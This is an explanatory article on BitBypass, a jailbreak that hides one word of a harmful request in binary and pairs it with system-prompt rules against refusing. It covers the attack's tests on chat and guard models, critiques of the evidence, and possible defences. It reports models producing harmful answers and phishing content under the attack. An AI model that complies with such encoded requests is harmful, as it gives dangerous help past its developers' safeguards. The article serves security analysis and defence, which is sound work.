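# BitBypass: a jailbreak that hides one word of a request as binary digits

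## How BitBypass hides a word

BitBypass is a jailbreak for large language models, meaning an input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. The attack writes one sensitive word of a request as zeros and ones and tells the model to decode the word and answer. Kalyan Nakka and Nitesh Saxena introduced it in *BitBypass* (2025) and tried it on five chat models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. They also tried it on five guard models, which are separate classifiers that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

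Nakka and Saxena, of the SPIES research lab at Texas A&M University, posted the first version of the paper on the preprint server arXiv in June 2025. Jimmy Dani announced on the lab's website on January 5, 2026 that EACL 2026, the European computational linguistics conference, had accepted it (*Paper accepted to EACL 2026*). In March 2026, Nakka and Saxena released a revised version with an experiment, suggested by reviewers, in which the attack encodes two or more words together. The paper, *BitBypass* (2026), was published that month in the *Findings* of EACL 2026, a companion volume to the main proceedings.

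The two also reported the weakness to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral through each company's reporting procedure. They give no dates and mention no reply or fix. Their test code is public, as is a set of 400 requests for phishing material they compiled for one experiment.

### Safety training and its gaps

A language model learns to write by predicting text from a very large collection, which doesn't teach it to refuse requests. Developers teach it this afterwards through safety training, which Nakka and Saxena call safety alignment. Their conference poster (2026) lists the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of the answers its developers want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's responses, and training makes the preferred ones more likely. In red-teaming, people deliberately attack the model so that developers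 can train it to resist the attacks that succeed.

These methods give the model a tendency to refuse, but they don't reliably remove knowledge from the model. The tendency also has to carry over from the requests in training to requests that nobody thought of. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that no training process can cover every situation that arises in real use, and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. A request with one word in binary is plausibly such a situation, though OpenAI was writing about model behavior in general, not this attack.

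Users can sometimes get harmful outputs without encoding anything, by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) divides jailbreak prompts into those written by hand and those generated by a program. BitBypass is a handwritten jailbreak because its instructions are a fixed text and the attacker picks the word to hide. It is also a black-box attack, which means the attacker needs access only to the model's inputs and outputs, not its weights.

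### Two messages

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. The user's message is what a person types into the chat window. The system prompt comes before it and contains instructions that developers can write through an API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model. For example, a shop might use the system prompt to tell a model that it is a customer service assistant and should discuss only orders and returns. The shop's customers normally don't see it.

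In BitBypass, the user message contains the hidden word in binary and the rest of the request as an ordinary sentence with a gap where the word belongs. The system prompt contains instructions to decode the word, fill the gap and answer the completed sentence.

Nakka and Saxena build the system prompt from three components:

- Restrictive rules, which they call "Curbed Capabilities", limit what the model may do in its reply. They took the idea from earlier jailbreaks and from prompt-writing advice, where narrowing a model's options had proved a good way to steer it.
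- A decoding function, a short piece of Python code, describes how to turn binary digits back into letters. It borrows from "Program-of-Thought" prompting, a technique from 2022 in which a model writes its reasoning as a program and an interpreter runs it.
- Redirection of attention, or "Focus Shifting", gives the model further work to do once it has the word. Its purpose is to keep the decoded word from setting off a refusal.

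Nakka and Saxena describe no interpreter in their set-up that would run the decoding function. The function is therefore only text in the prompt, and the model has to work out the letters itself.

### A harmless example

Computers store each letter as a number. In ASCII, the standard table of character codes, a lowercase "c" is 99, "a" is 97 and "t" is 116. In base two, with eight digits each, those numbers are 01100011, 01100001 and 01110100. BitBypass puts hyphens between the groups, so the word "cat" becomes:

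01100011-01100001-01110100

A three-letter word becomes 24 digits and two hyphens. A word of *n* letters becomes 8*n* digits and *n* − 1 hyphens, or 9*n* − 1 characters in total. Nakka and Saxena call the result a bitstream.

If the request is "How often should I feed a cat?", the user's message contains the bitstream for "cat" and the question with that word missing. A model that follows the system prompt decodes the bitstream, completes the question and answers it. Hiding the word makes no difference here, because no developer trains a model to refuse questions about cats. It matters only when the plain word would have led to a refusal.

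BitBypass changes the spelling of a word, much as Morse code would, and earlier jailbreaks had already used other codes. The zeros and ones in a BitBypass prompt are typed characters. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, pieces that are often a word or part of one, and the model works with those. The typed digits go through the tokenizer like any other characters. The computer also stores each digit as a character: a typed 0 is 00110000 in memory, and a typed 1 is 00110001. The bitstream for "cat" therefore takes up 208 bits, where the word itself takes 24. The word "bitstream" can mislead because Nakka and Saxena present the attack as exploiting the "fundamental information representation of data as continuous bits", which sounds as if the attack reached beneath the text to the machine's own memory.

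The BitBypass paper also distinguishes the attack from prompt engineering, which means wording instructions to get a desired response from a model. This distinction is hard to accept because half of the attack is a carefully worded system prompt.

### Why it should work

Nakka and Saxena start from the idea that a sensitive word can trigger the model's safety training. Writing the word in binary removes that trigger from the text the model first receives. The model can't answer a request it can't recover, so the attack includes the decoding instructions. Once the model decodes the word, it has the whole request, which can again trigger its safety training. The redirection is meant to prevent a refusal at that point.

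A model that gives a relevant and detailed answer to a BitBypass prompt must have recovered the hidden word at some point. The low refusal rate therefore shows only that recovering the word didn't lead to a refusal. Nakka and Saxena go too far when they take it to mean that the model failed to identify the bitstream as a sensitive word. The encoding might explain the low rate, or the system prompt might have made refusal less likely however the word was written. When Nakka and Saxena removed parts of the attack, they found that the restrictive rules mattered most.

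For further support, the BitBypass paper compares token counts for plain requests and their BitBypass versions, using ten tokenizers from models such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-4. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the average for AdvBench, here a set of 50 harmful test requests, rose from about 19 tokens to 452. Across all ten tokenizers and two sets of requests, the increase was roughly 2,430%. The paper suggests that the attack may trick models by breaking up the words of the request so thoroughly.

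The arithmetic is evidence against that explanation. A token covers at least one character, so a ten-letter word, which takes 89 characters in binary, can add at most 89 tokens. The hidden word would need nearly 50 letters to account for the whole increase with GPT-4's tokenizer. Most of the extra tokens must come from other text in the prompt, and nothing about that text should make the tokenizer break it up. The count shows that BitBypass prompts are long, but it is weak evidence about whether fragmentation causes the models to comply. Also, none of the ten tokenizers came from the five chat models under attack.

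A second analysis measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model. Nakka and Saxena ran five small language models and four guard models on the user's message from BitBypass and on messages in five other codes. The BitBypass messages had high perplexity, comparable to messages in Base64 (a common way of writing data as letters and digits), hexadecimal and Morse code, even though BitBypass encodes only one word and the others encode the whole request. Nakka and Saxena take this to mean that the models could not understand the messages. But an unexpected text can still be easy to decode, and BitBypass only works if the model can decode it. The finding fits a simpler idea, that the prompts look unlike ordinary requests and so perhaps unlike the requests in safety training. It doesn't test that idea, because nobody varied how familiar the code was to a model and measured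 the effect on its refusals.

### Who controls the system prompt

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and can do. Nakka and Saxena call theirs an "Open Access Jailbreak Attack". The attacker wants harmful information, knows how to write software that uses a model's API, and can pay for the service. They can set the system prompt, the user's message, and options such as the maximum length of a reply and how much randomness goes into it. The attacker is a customer of the company that offers the model and doesn't need to break into anyone's product.

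Companies give some instructions more weight than others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, reserves the term "system message" for messages from OpenAI itself and calls API customers' instructions "developer messages". The BitBypass system prompt is a developer message in these terms. Developer messages outrank the user's, but both rank below fixed rules against serious harm, which no customer may override. A model that behaved as OpenAI intends would decode the word and refuse the completed request if it broke those rules. Ranking developer messages above user messages gives no protection here, because the two messages in BitBypass come from one person and work together without conflicting. The model can't detect that they come from one person because, according to the *Model Spec*, a model in an API application can't detect whether there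 is an end user distinct from the developer.

An ordinary chat user usually has less control over what the model receives. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's website and its desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with a system prompt, which the company updates from time to time, and that these updates don't apply to the API. Someone typing into the app adds a user message below Anthropic's instructions, but with an API account the same person can write their own system prompt. Some chat products, such as ChatGPT, also let people create custom versions with their own instructions. Anyone who runs an openly downloadable model, such as Llama or Mixtral, on their own hardware controls everything the model receives.

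Nakka and Saxena acknowledge that restricting access to the system prompt could greatly weaken BitBypass. They also wrote a variant for chat windows that uses an ordinary system prompt and puts the decoding tasks in the user's message. They tried it on ChatGPT with a later version of GPT-4o, on Google's Gemini chat with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and on the hosting company Together AI's chat service with Llama 4 Maverick. They report that it worked on all three and show an example from each, which suggests that ordinary users can sometimes carry out the attack. They give no success rates for these services.

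## Tests on five chat models

BitBypass got a harmful and useful answer to 64% of one set of requests, averaged over the five chat models, compared with about 12% when the requests were in plain words. Nakka and Saxena sent each model two sets of harmful requests. The first was a version of AdvBench cut down to 50 requests. The second, Behaviors, comes from the developers of DRA, one of the attacks compared with BitBypass, and has 120 requests from earlier datasets, papers and competitions.

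A program searched each response for phrases on a list of typical refusals, and the refusal rate is the share of responses that contained one. GPT-4o then read each response alongside the original request and gave it two scores from 0 to 5, one for harmfulness and one for quality. The attack success rate is the share of responses that scored at least 3 on both. A 3 for harmfulness means the response raises significant concerns, such as advice that could lead to harm, and a 3 for quality means it is generally relevant and detailed enough.

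The tables in the first version of the paper give these success rates for BitBypass on AdvBench:

| Model | Attack success rate | Successes out of 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% | 39 | 65–87% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70% | 35 | 56–81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66% | 33 | 52–78% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 30 | 46–72% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 23 | 33–60% |

The counts and intervals are calculated from the published rates, assuming one response per request. The intervals roughly show how much a rate might change with a different sample of 50 similar requests. Gemini was clearly easier to attack than GPT-4o, but 50 requests are too few to rank the three models with rates between theirs. The revised paper's text gives the lowest success rate on either set of requests as just above 48%, which conflicts with the 46% for GPT-4o. The AdvBench average is 64% either way.

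On Behaviors, BitBypass succeeded 59% of the time on average. Nakka and Saxena report gains over plain requests of 433% on AdvBench and 638% on Behaviors. These percentages are so large partly because plain requests rarely succeeded, at implied rates of about 12% and 8%. Average refusal rates fell from roughly 88% to 14% on AdvBench and from roughly 83% to 20% on Behaviors, with the starting rates derived by the same kind of calculation. In both sets, every model refused less than 28% of the BitBypass requests, compared with about two-thirds or more of the plain ones.

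### Responses that were neither refusals nor successes

On AdvBench, 14% of responses to BitBypass counted as refusals and 64% as successes, so at least 22% were neither. On Behaviors, at least 21% were neither. Some of these responses may have been vague, and others may have been refusals in unusual words. The model may also have decoded the hidden word wrongly and answered a different question.

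The refusal rate probably makes the attack look better than it was. It is based on counting responses that contain certain phrases, and the restrictive rules in the BitBypass system prompt discourage phrases of that kind. A model that obeyed the rules but still declined to help would count as not having refused. This is an inference from the design of the attack and the published rates, since Nakka and Saxena don't sort the leftover responses into types. It matters because their claim that BitBypass is "highly stealthy" rests on the refusal rate.

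The success rate is more informative because GPT-4o evaluates the whole answer, but the rate depends heavily on that model's judgment. GPT-4o was also one of the five models attacked, so it graded its own answers. The attack succeeded least often against GPT-4o, which might mean that its safety training worked better or that it rated its own answers as less harmful than they were. Nakka and Saxena cite earlier research on language models as judges, but they don't report checking these scores against human ratings.

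### Four rival attacks

Nakka and Saxena ran four other jailbreaks on the same models and requests:

- AutoDAN evolves a prompt over many generations, keeping the variants that work best on a model whose internals the attacker can read.
- Base64 rewrites the whole request in the code of that name.
- DeepInception places the request inside a story within a story.
- DRA disguises the request and guides the model to put it back together.

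BitBypass had the highest average success rate and the lowest average refusal rate on both sets of requests, AdvBench and Behaviors. It ranked second in success rate on Llama with the AdvBench requests and on Gemini and Mixtral with the Behaviors requests, and first in every other case.

Some of BitBypass's leads were also very narrow. On GPT-4o with AdvBench, it succeeded 46% of the time and AutoDAN 44%, a difference of one request in 50. Rerunning the test could easily reverse that order. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated tests on four small models with random sampling turned off, and between 1% and 4.3% of the refusal verdicts still changed, which would be up to two verdicts on 50 requests. The BitBypass paper calls its lead over the rivals significant but reports no statistical test.

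The comparison may also have favored BitBypass. AutoDAN needs access to a model's internals, so Nakka and Saxena followed its developers' procedure for transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares prompts on one model and reuses them on others. The prompts therefore aren't fitted to the models that receive them. They ran the other three jailbreaks with their published default settings. The paper doesn't say whether they adjusted the wording of BitBypass while testing it on these five models, which would have given it an advantage. The results are good evidence that BitBypass was competitive with known jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that it was better than all of them.

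### Phishing requests

For a third test, Nakka and Saxena used their own set of 400 phishing requests, 20 in each of 20 categories such as fake customer support messages and survey scams. They produced the requests by asking GPT-4o, through ChatGPT, to list things it could not answer. With BitBypass, 68% to 92% of responses counted as phishing content, depending on the model.

These rates aren't comparable with the AdvBench results because the requests are of a different kind and a different judge, a classifier based on Llama 2 13B, gave only yes-or-no verdicts. Plain requests also worked to some extent on every model except Claude, though the answers came with warnings or were labeled as fictional or educational. Under BitBypass, however, Claude produced the largest number of accurate phishing responses.

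A yes-or-no judge can be badly wrong about such responses. Zhang and colleagues tried one on answers to harmless plain-text requests, which involved no attack, and it reported a successful jailbreak for 61% to 70% of them. In effect, it was detecting whether the model had answered. The phishing test used a different judge, which was instructed to count only clear and harmful examples. Nakka and Saxena also checked most of the phishing responses themselves and found that they matched the requests. But they didn't run harmless requests through the judge, so its false-alarm rate in this test is unknown.

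### Removing parts of the attack

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. The first version of the paper has four ablations of BitBypass, and the revision adds a fifth.

The restrictive rules mattered far more than anything else. Removing them cut the average success rate on AdvBench from 64% to 20%. On Claude the rate fell from 66% to 0%, even though the request still contained the bitstream and the system prompt still explained how to decode it. Claude's safety training was evidently enough to stop the encoded requests without the rules.

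The other single changes had little effect on the averages. Without the hyphens between groups of eight digits, the average was 58%, a difference of 15 responses out of 250. The attack worked about as well without the Python decoding function, which suggests that the models didn't need to be told how to read binary. Encoding two or more words together also made little difference. Nakka and Saxena take this last result as a sign of how serious the weakness is. It could mean that hiding one word is enough, or that hiding words contributes little to the attack's success.

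Results on some individual models changed much more than the averages. Across these three ablations and both sets of requests, changes in the attack's success rate on a single model ranged from a fall of 22 percentage points to a rise of 18, so on at least one model the attack worked better after a change that was supposed to weaken it. No ablation removes only the redirection of attention, which is meant to keep the decoded word from causing a refusal. There is therefore no direct evidence for the paper's claim that this component is crucial.

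The remaining ablation is Nakka and Saxena's variant for chat windows, whose system prompt is one neutral sentence. Even without the rules that discourage refusals, the attack succeeded about 30% of the time on average, well above the 12% for plain requests. This supports their claim that the encoding matters.

The support is limited, however, because this variant also puts the decoding tasks in the user's message, and those tasks could account for some of the gain. The wording around the bitstream clearly had some influence, since this variant scored 30%, compared with 20% for the one that kept the decoding function and the redirection but dropped the rules.

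### The missing control

None of these tests separates the effect of the encoding from the effect of the instructions. Separating them would require a control in which the model receives the full system prompt but the sensitive word is in ordinary letters. In the harmless cat example, the user's message would contain "cat" instead of the bitstream, and the rules and the redirection would stay the same.

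If requests with the system prompt's rules but no binary encoding succeeded about 60% of the time, the encoding would add almost nothing, and BitBypass would be an ordinary jailbreak that relies on a strict system prompt. If they succeeded about 12% of the time, the rules would be useless without the encoding. The published ablations show that the attack needs the rules for most of its success, but they don't show whether the rules would be enough without the encoding. The paper's token counts don't show this either, because most of the extra tokens must come from the instructions.

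Zhang and colleagues ran the missing kind of control with other encodings, on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. Their main encoding replaces some Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look the same, such as the "c" and "a" in "cat" but not the "t". A sentence before each request names its encoding. For the control, they kept that sentence but left the request in ordinary letters.

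Their measure is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the refusal rate for harmless ones, which they call the harm gap. A large gap means that the model is responding to what the request asks for. A gap of zero means that it refuses both kinds equally often. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Plain request | Added sentence, plain request | Added sentence, encoded request |
|---|---|---|---|
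| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 16 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82 | 80 | 55 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 80 | 52 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 48 | 27 |

On Llama, the sentence caused most of the loss even with no letters altered. The model refused 10% of the harmless requests in plain form and 83% when the sentence came before them. Tülu showed the same pattern less strongly. On Qwen, the sentence made almost no difference, and the whole loss came from the altered letters. The total loss on Mistral was small enough to be due to chance.

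These results don't show how much of BitBypass's effect comes from the bitstream and how much from the text around it. The added sentence only names an encoding, and Zhang and colleagues used no system prompt, whereas BitBypass has a long one full of rules. They measured refusals, not whether an attack produced anything useful. Their models were also much smaller than most or all of the five in the BitBypass tests and reacted very differently, refusing between 88% and 98% of the encoded harmful requests and refusing harmless requests far more often when encoded than in plain form. Still, the text around an encoded request can have a large effect by itself, and the size of that effect depends on the model. Nobody can therefore safely assume that the bitstream is responsible for the results in the BitBypass paper, and a control on one model wouldn't show whether it is responsible in the other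 four.

Harmless requests would have been useful in the BitBypass tests too, since all three of the paper's request sets are harmful. When the attack's success rate on Claude fell to 0% without the rules, Claude might have recognized what each request was asking for, or it might have been refusing anything that contained a bitstream, including harmless questions. Refusing every bitstream would protect against the attack but would be poor evidence that the model understood the requests. Leaving out harmless requests is common. Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on attacks that transform a request, not including BitBypass, and only one reported how often models wrongly flagged harmless requests in the same form.

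### Later models

The developers have since replaced all five chat models with newer ones, but Nakka and Saxena's poster for the 2026 conference lists only those five. The BitBypass paper describes the weakness as "active and persistent" based on one example from each of three chat services, and it doesn't report how many attempts each example took. The paper also leaves open whether BitBypass works on models with strong reasoning abilities, which might have more opportunity to notice what the decoded request means.

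There appears to be no published test of BitBypass on current models, though a small one would be easy to miss. People who test newer models still use encodings. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers to disguise the model's inputs and outputs. Most of the 28 came from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards through Anthropic's bug bounty program and the British and American government AI safety institutes. The academic sources it cites for the others date from 2023 and 2024, before BitBypass.

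## Tests on guard models

A company can run a guard model alongside its chat model as an extra defense. Nakka and Saxena tested OpenAI's Moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and Google's ShieldGemma. All five missed more harmful requests when BitBypass disguised them.

A guard can check the prompt before it reaches the chat model, the response before it reaches the user, or both. If the guard labels the text unsafe, the service can block it. Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained further for this task. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) explains that software puts the prompt into a template that describes the task, and the guard generates a short text that begins with "safe" or "unsafe". OpenAI's service marks the text as flagged or not flagged.

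The bypass rate is the share of harmful prompts that a guard fails to flag. Depending on the guard and dataset, it ranged from 0% to 18% for plain requests from AdvBench and Behaviors, and from 22% to 93% for BitBypass. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 resisted the attack best, and Nakka and Saxena concede that strong guards can recognize the disguise and block much of the attack.

The BitBypass paper doesn't specify whether the guards received the system prompt along with the user's message. If they did, they could flag its rules against refusing without decoding the hidden word. The paper's perplexity analysis used only the user's message, so the guard test may have done the same. This test had no harmless requests either, so the better guards may have been reacting only to the digits.

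To succeed against a guarded service, an attack must get past the guard and then get a harmful answer from the chat model. Nakka and Saxena measured these two steps separately. If a guard lets through 93% of prompts and a chat model gives harmful, useful answers to 64%, between 57% and 64% of the requests would succeed against both, depending on how much the two groups overlap. If the guard lets through only 22%, the combined rate could be between zero and 22%.

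### Perplexity and the guards

Nakka and Saxena take the high perplexity of BitBypass messages as a sign that the guards couldn't understand them. If that were why guards miss the attack, the guards with the highest perplexity should miss it most often. Their own figures for AdvBench point the other way:

| Guard | Perplexity, BitBypass | Perplexity, Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 4.31 | 11.96 |
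| Llama Guard 2 | 38.69 | 15.96 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.78 | 18.19 |
| ShieldGemma | 5.57 | 19.09 |

The two guards with the highest perplexity on BitBypass messages also caught the attack best. The Behaviors figures follow the same pattern. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma had much lower perplexity on BitBypass messages than on Base64 ones, so high perplexity is unlikely to explain why they missed the attack.

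Perplexities from different models aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that high perplexity helps a guard. Perplexity is an average per token, and a model choosing among *k* equally likely tokens at every step has a perplexity of *k*. On a string of random binary digits, a model whose tokenizer splits the string into single digits chooses between two options each time and has a perplexity of 2. A model whose tokenizer takes three digits at a time chooses among eight and has a perplexity of 8, though it predicts the digits equally well. Llama 3's tokenizer groups digits in this way, while those of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 take them singly.

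Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 both come from the Llama 3 family, so the tokenizer could account for much of the difference. The general-purpose models behind the guards had a similar pattern, with 4.05 for Llama 2 7B, 5.46 for Gemma 2 9B and 16.78 for Llama 3.1 8B. The figures probably reflect those models more than the guards' ability to detect harm.

### Whole requests in code

Llama Guard 3 did much worse in a later test with fully encoded requests. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave it 100 harmful requests in each of 19 encodings, with a short phrase that named the encoding. It blocked none of the requests in Base64 or binary. WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute Ai2, also blocked none in either encoding. The published rates imply that Llama Guard 3 blocked about 98 of the same 100 requests when they were written in plain words.

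One possible reason for the contrast is that BitBypass leaves most of the sentence readable. A reader who knows no binary can still tell that the harmless example asks about feeding something. A harmful request with one word missing may likewise contain enough for a guard model to flag it. Other results in *Unread or Unenforced?* fit this hypothesis. Llama Guard 3 blocked 65 of 100 requests when the words were intact but in reverse order, and none when the order of the characters was reversed.

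Other explanations are possible. A guard might manage to decode one short word but not a whole sentence, and the two tests used different requests and surrounding text. Nakka and Saxena don't report replacing the bitstream with a blank, which would be a simple check. If Llama Guard 3 flagged those messages just as often, it would be responding to the readable part.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues also tested whether guards fail to recover the hidden content or recover it and still output "safe". They trained a probe, a simple classifier of a guard's internal activity, to separate harmful from harmless plain requests and applied it to the encoded ones. After they controlled for text length and other false signals, the probe gave no reliable reading for binary or any other true cipher. With invisible characters in the text, it detected harmful content in roughly 7 or 8 prompts per 100 that the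 guards nevertheless passed. More training on verdicts might fix these failures, but nobody knows yet whether it would help with binary.

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards on English and Chinese prompts, some of them encoded in schemes such as Base64, URL encoding and the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. Their F1 scores combine the share of unsafe texts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. PolyGuard-8B had the best score on prompts overall, 91%, but scored only 5% on the encoded ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had the best score on encoded prompts, 55%, compared with 73% on prompts overall. URL encoding may have helped it, since that scheme leaves English letters unchanged, but Wu and colleagues don't give results for each scheme.

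Some of the other scores on encoded prompts are less impressive than they look. Both sizes of ShieldGemma scored exactly 47.32%, and Llama Guard 2 scored 47.46%. All three tend to flag safe text as unsafe. The ShieldGemma models may have flagged every encoded prompt, which would explain their identical scores. If so, only about 31% of those prompts were labeled "unsafe" in the benchmark, although they came from a collection of harmful requests. Three language models chose the labels by majority vote, and they may have failed to decode some of the prompts.

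Llama Guard 2's good result against BitBypass may therefore be partly due to overblocking. Overblocking can't fully explain it, though, because ShieldGemma also overblocks and caught less of the attack. Llama Guard 3's result is more convincing, because in TRACE it missed unsafe text far more often than it flagged safe text.

### Decoding before classification

A service could decode a prompt before the guard checks it. Yang and colleagues built DecipherGuard this way, adding a layer in front of Llama Guard 3. The layer tries to decode the input as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the input is in Zulu and, if so, translates it. Otherwise it tries each shift of the Caesar cipher until a language detector detects English. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the guard on 940 jailbreak prompts.

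Decoding and fine-tuning together raised detection of Base64 attacks from 2.55% to 98.74%. Across all ten types of attack in the test, decoding alone raised detection from about 58% to 76%, fine-tuning alone raised it to 92%, and the two together raised it to 94%. The fine-tuning used examples of the same ten types, so it may help less against a new type.

DecipherGuard in this form would probably pass the bitstream in a BitBypass message to the guard unchanged. It has no binary decoder and treats the input as a single block. A mostly English message isn't valid Base64 or Zulu, and the language detector would probably accept it as English before any letters were shifted.

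A decoder for this attack would be easy to write. It would search for groups of eight binary digits, convert them to letters and pass the decoded word to the guard with the rest of the message. But an attacker could switch to another code, so the service would need a decoder for each code it covered, and each decoder would have to search within the text.

Decoding would have little effect on legitimate users. Yang and colleagues' decoding layer added 37.7 milliseconds to a check that took 333, and nearly all of the added time was for the Caesar cipher. Their published scores imply that decoding alone left false alarms at about 0.1% of safe prompts, while the full system had about 1.1%. However, none of those safe prompts was encoded. The guard should still allow a student's request for help with a binary exercise, because it would classify the decoded word and not the digits.

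### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose a filter that needs no decoder. Tokenizers have long tokens for common pieces of language but break encoded text into short ones. For example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, averaging 4.8 characters each, but needs 294 tokens for the same passage in a Caesar cipher, averaging 2.1. The filter flags any text that averages fewer characters per token than a threshold, which they set between 2.69 and 2.92 depending on the tokenizer. It separated binary text from ordinary prompts with more than 99% accuracy, but every character of those binary texts was encoded.

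Encoding one word lowers the average number of characters per token less than encoding a whole message. A plain AdvBench request has about 19 tokens averaging 4.8 characters, or 91 characters in total. A ten-letter word in BitBypass form adds 89 characters, which GPT-4o's tokenizer would split into about 39 tokens because it takes at most three digits at a time. The message would then average roughly 3.1 characters per token, just above the GPT-4o threshold of 2.92, so the filter would not flag it. With a tokenizer that takes digits singly, the average would be about 1.7 and the filter would flag it. Adding a long English system prompt would raise the average in both cases.

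For mixed text, Zychlinski and Kainan suggest applying the filter to a few tokens at a time. They give one example, a Base64 passage inside ordinary text, and report no error rates. A window of five tokens would very likely catch a bitstream, but the same calculation would also flag many phone numbers and order numbers, and perhaps parts of computer code. Even the basic filter has trouble with Chinese and Arabic, because ordinary text in those languages also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokenizer to identify such text.

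The filter adds almost no computation, since the service has to tokenize the prompt anyway. But it detects encoding whether or not the hidden word is harmful, so it would treat "cat" in binary like any other hidden word. It would be more useful for deciding which messages to decode than which to block.

### Checking the response

A BitBypass answer is supposed to come back in ordinary language, so a guard that checks responses doesn't need to decode the request and would work the same way however many words the attacker had hidden. According to *Unread or Unenforced?*, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran jailbreaks through filters on both prompts and responses and found that at least one filter caught nearly every attack.

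The results in TRACE are less encouraging. Llama Guard 3 scored 66% on final responses overall but 3% on responses to encoded prompts. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which had the best overall score on responses, fell from 86% to 35%. The guards received the encoded prompt along with each response, which may have made their judgments less accurate, and the chat models may have answered some prompts in code or decoded them wrongly. Wu and colleagues don't separate these possibilities. Giving the guard only the response, or the response with a decoded prompt, might work better.

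Checking responses can also inconvenience legitimate users. YuFeng-XGuard-8B wrongly flagged about 15% of the safe responses in TRACE and missed about 11% of the unsafe ones. Most prompts in the benchmark are harmful, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary use could be quite different. A service that checks the full response before showing it also makes every user wait longer for the first words.

### Screening the system prompt

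Nakka and Saxena propose screening system prompts by perplexity, because the attack relies heavily on the restrictive rules in its system prompt. They haven't tested the idea, and their perplexity figures don't cover system prompts. The BitBypass system prompt is mostly plain English, which shouldn't have unusually high perplexity, so a filter strict enough to catch it would probably catch many legitimate ones too.

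Perplexity filters have done poorly on user prompts. Yang and colleagues tested one that caught about 29% of jailbreaks and, judging by their published scores, wrongly flagged about 27% of safe prompts. Zychlinski and Kainan found that perplexity alone didn't clearly separate encoded prompts from ordinary ones. A false alarm on a system prompt would do more damage than one on a user's message, because it could shut down a developer's whole application.

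A guard that evaluates the system prompt's instructions seems more promising. The rules that discourage refusals are in plain English, so the guard could flag them however the attacker encoded the hidden word. It would need to distinguish them from strict rules that many businesses legitimately use, such as an instruction to discuss only orders and returns. Neither kind of screening would stop an attacker who runs an open model on their own hardware and can leave out the guard.

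## BitBypass among jailbreaks that encode text

Researchers had been hiding harmful requests in encoded text for about two years when BitBypass appeared. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tried 30 jailbreaks on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. One of the simplest was to write the whole request in Base64, in which "cat" becomes Y2F0, and tell the model to reply in Base64 too. Of 32 harmful requests sent this way, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% and Claude to 38%. When the same requests were sent as ordinary text, GPT-4 answered 3% and Claude answered none.

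Their explanation is mismatched generalization. A model learns to read from a huge, varied collection of text that includes some Base64. Safety training uses a much smaller, narrower set of examples, probably with few or no Base64 requests. The model can therefore follow requests written in Base64, but its tendency to refuse harmful ones may not carry over.

An attack that encodes text works only if the model can read the code but its safety training doesn't cover it. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer than GPT-4 against Base64 requests only because it was less capable and couldn't read Base64 well enough. It gave on-topic answers to 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't understand the requests.

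Wei and colleagues had only indirect support for the explanation because they couldn't inspect the companies' training data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still builds on it to examine whether attacks that a model resists one at a time succeed in combination. The explanation also fits BitBypass, since the five chat models could evidently read binary and probably saw few requests with a binary word in them during safety training.

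But *Jailbroken* describes a second cause, competing objectives, which fits BitBypass at least as well. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, for example by forbidding the usual wording of a refusal. This method alone succeeded on 25% of the requests with GPT-4 and 16% with Claude. Combining it with Base64 and a prescribed opening for the reply succeeded on 56% with GPT-4 and 66% with Claude.

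BitBypass also combines a code with restrictive rules. It lost most of its success without the rules, so mismatched generalization is probably not the whole explanation. Nakka and Saxena compared BitBypass with Base64 but not with these combinations, which are more like it.

### Four related attacks

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced CipherChat, in which the user and the model both write in a cipher. Three more attacks followed in February 2024. *ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) draws a sensitive word as a picture made of keyboard characters. *CodeChameleon* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) scrambles the request and wraps it in a programming task. *Making Them Ask and Answer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DRA, which turns the request into a puzzle for the model to solve in its reply.

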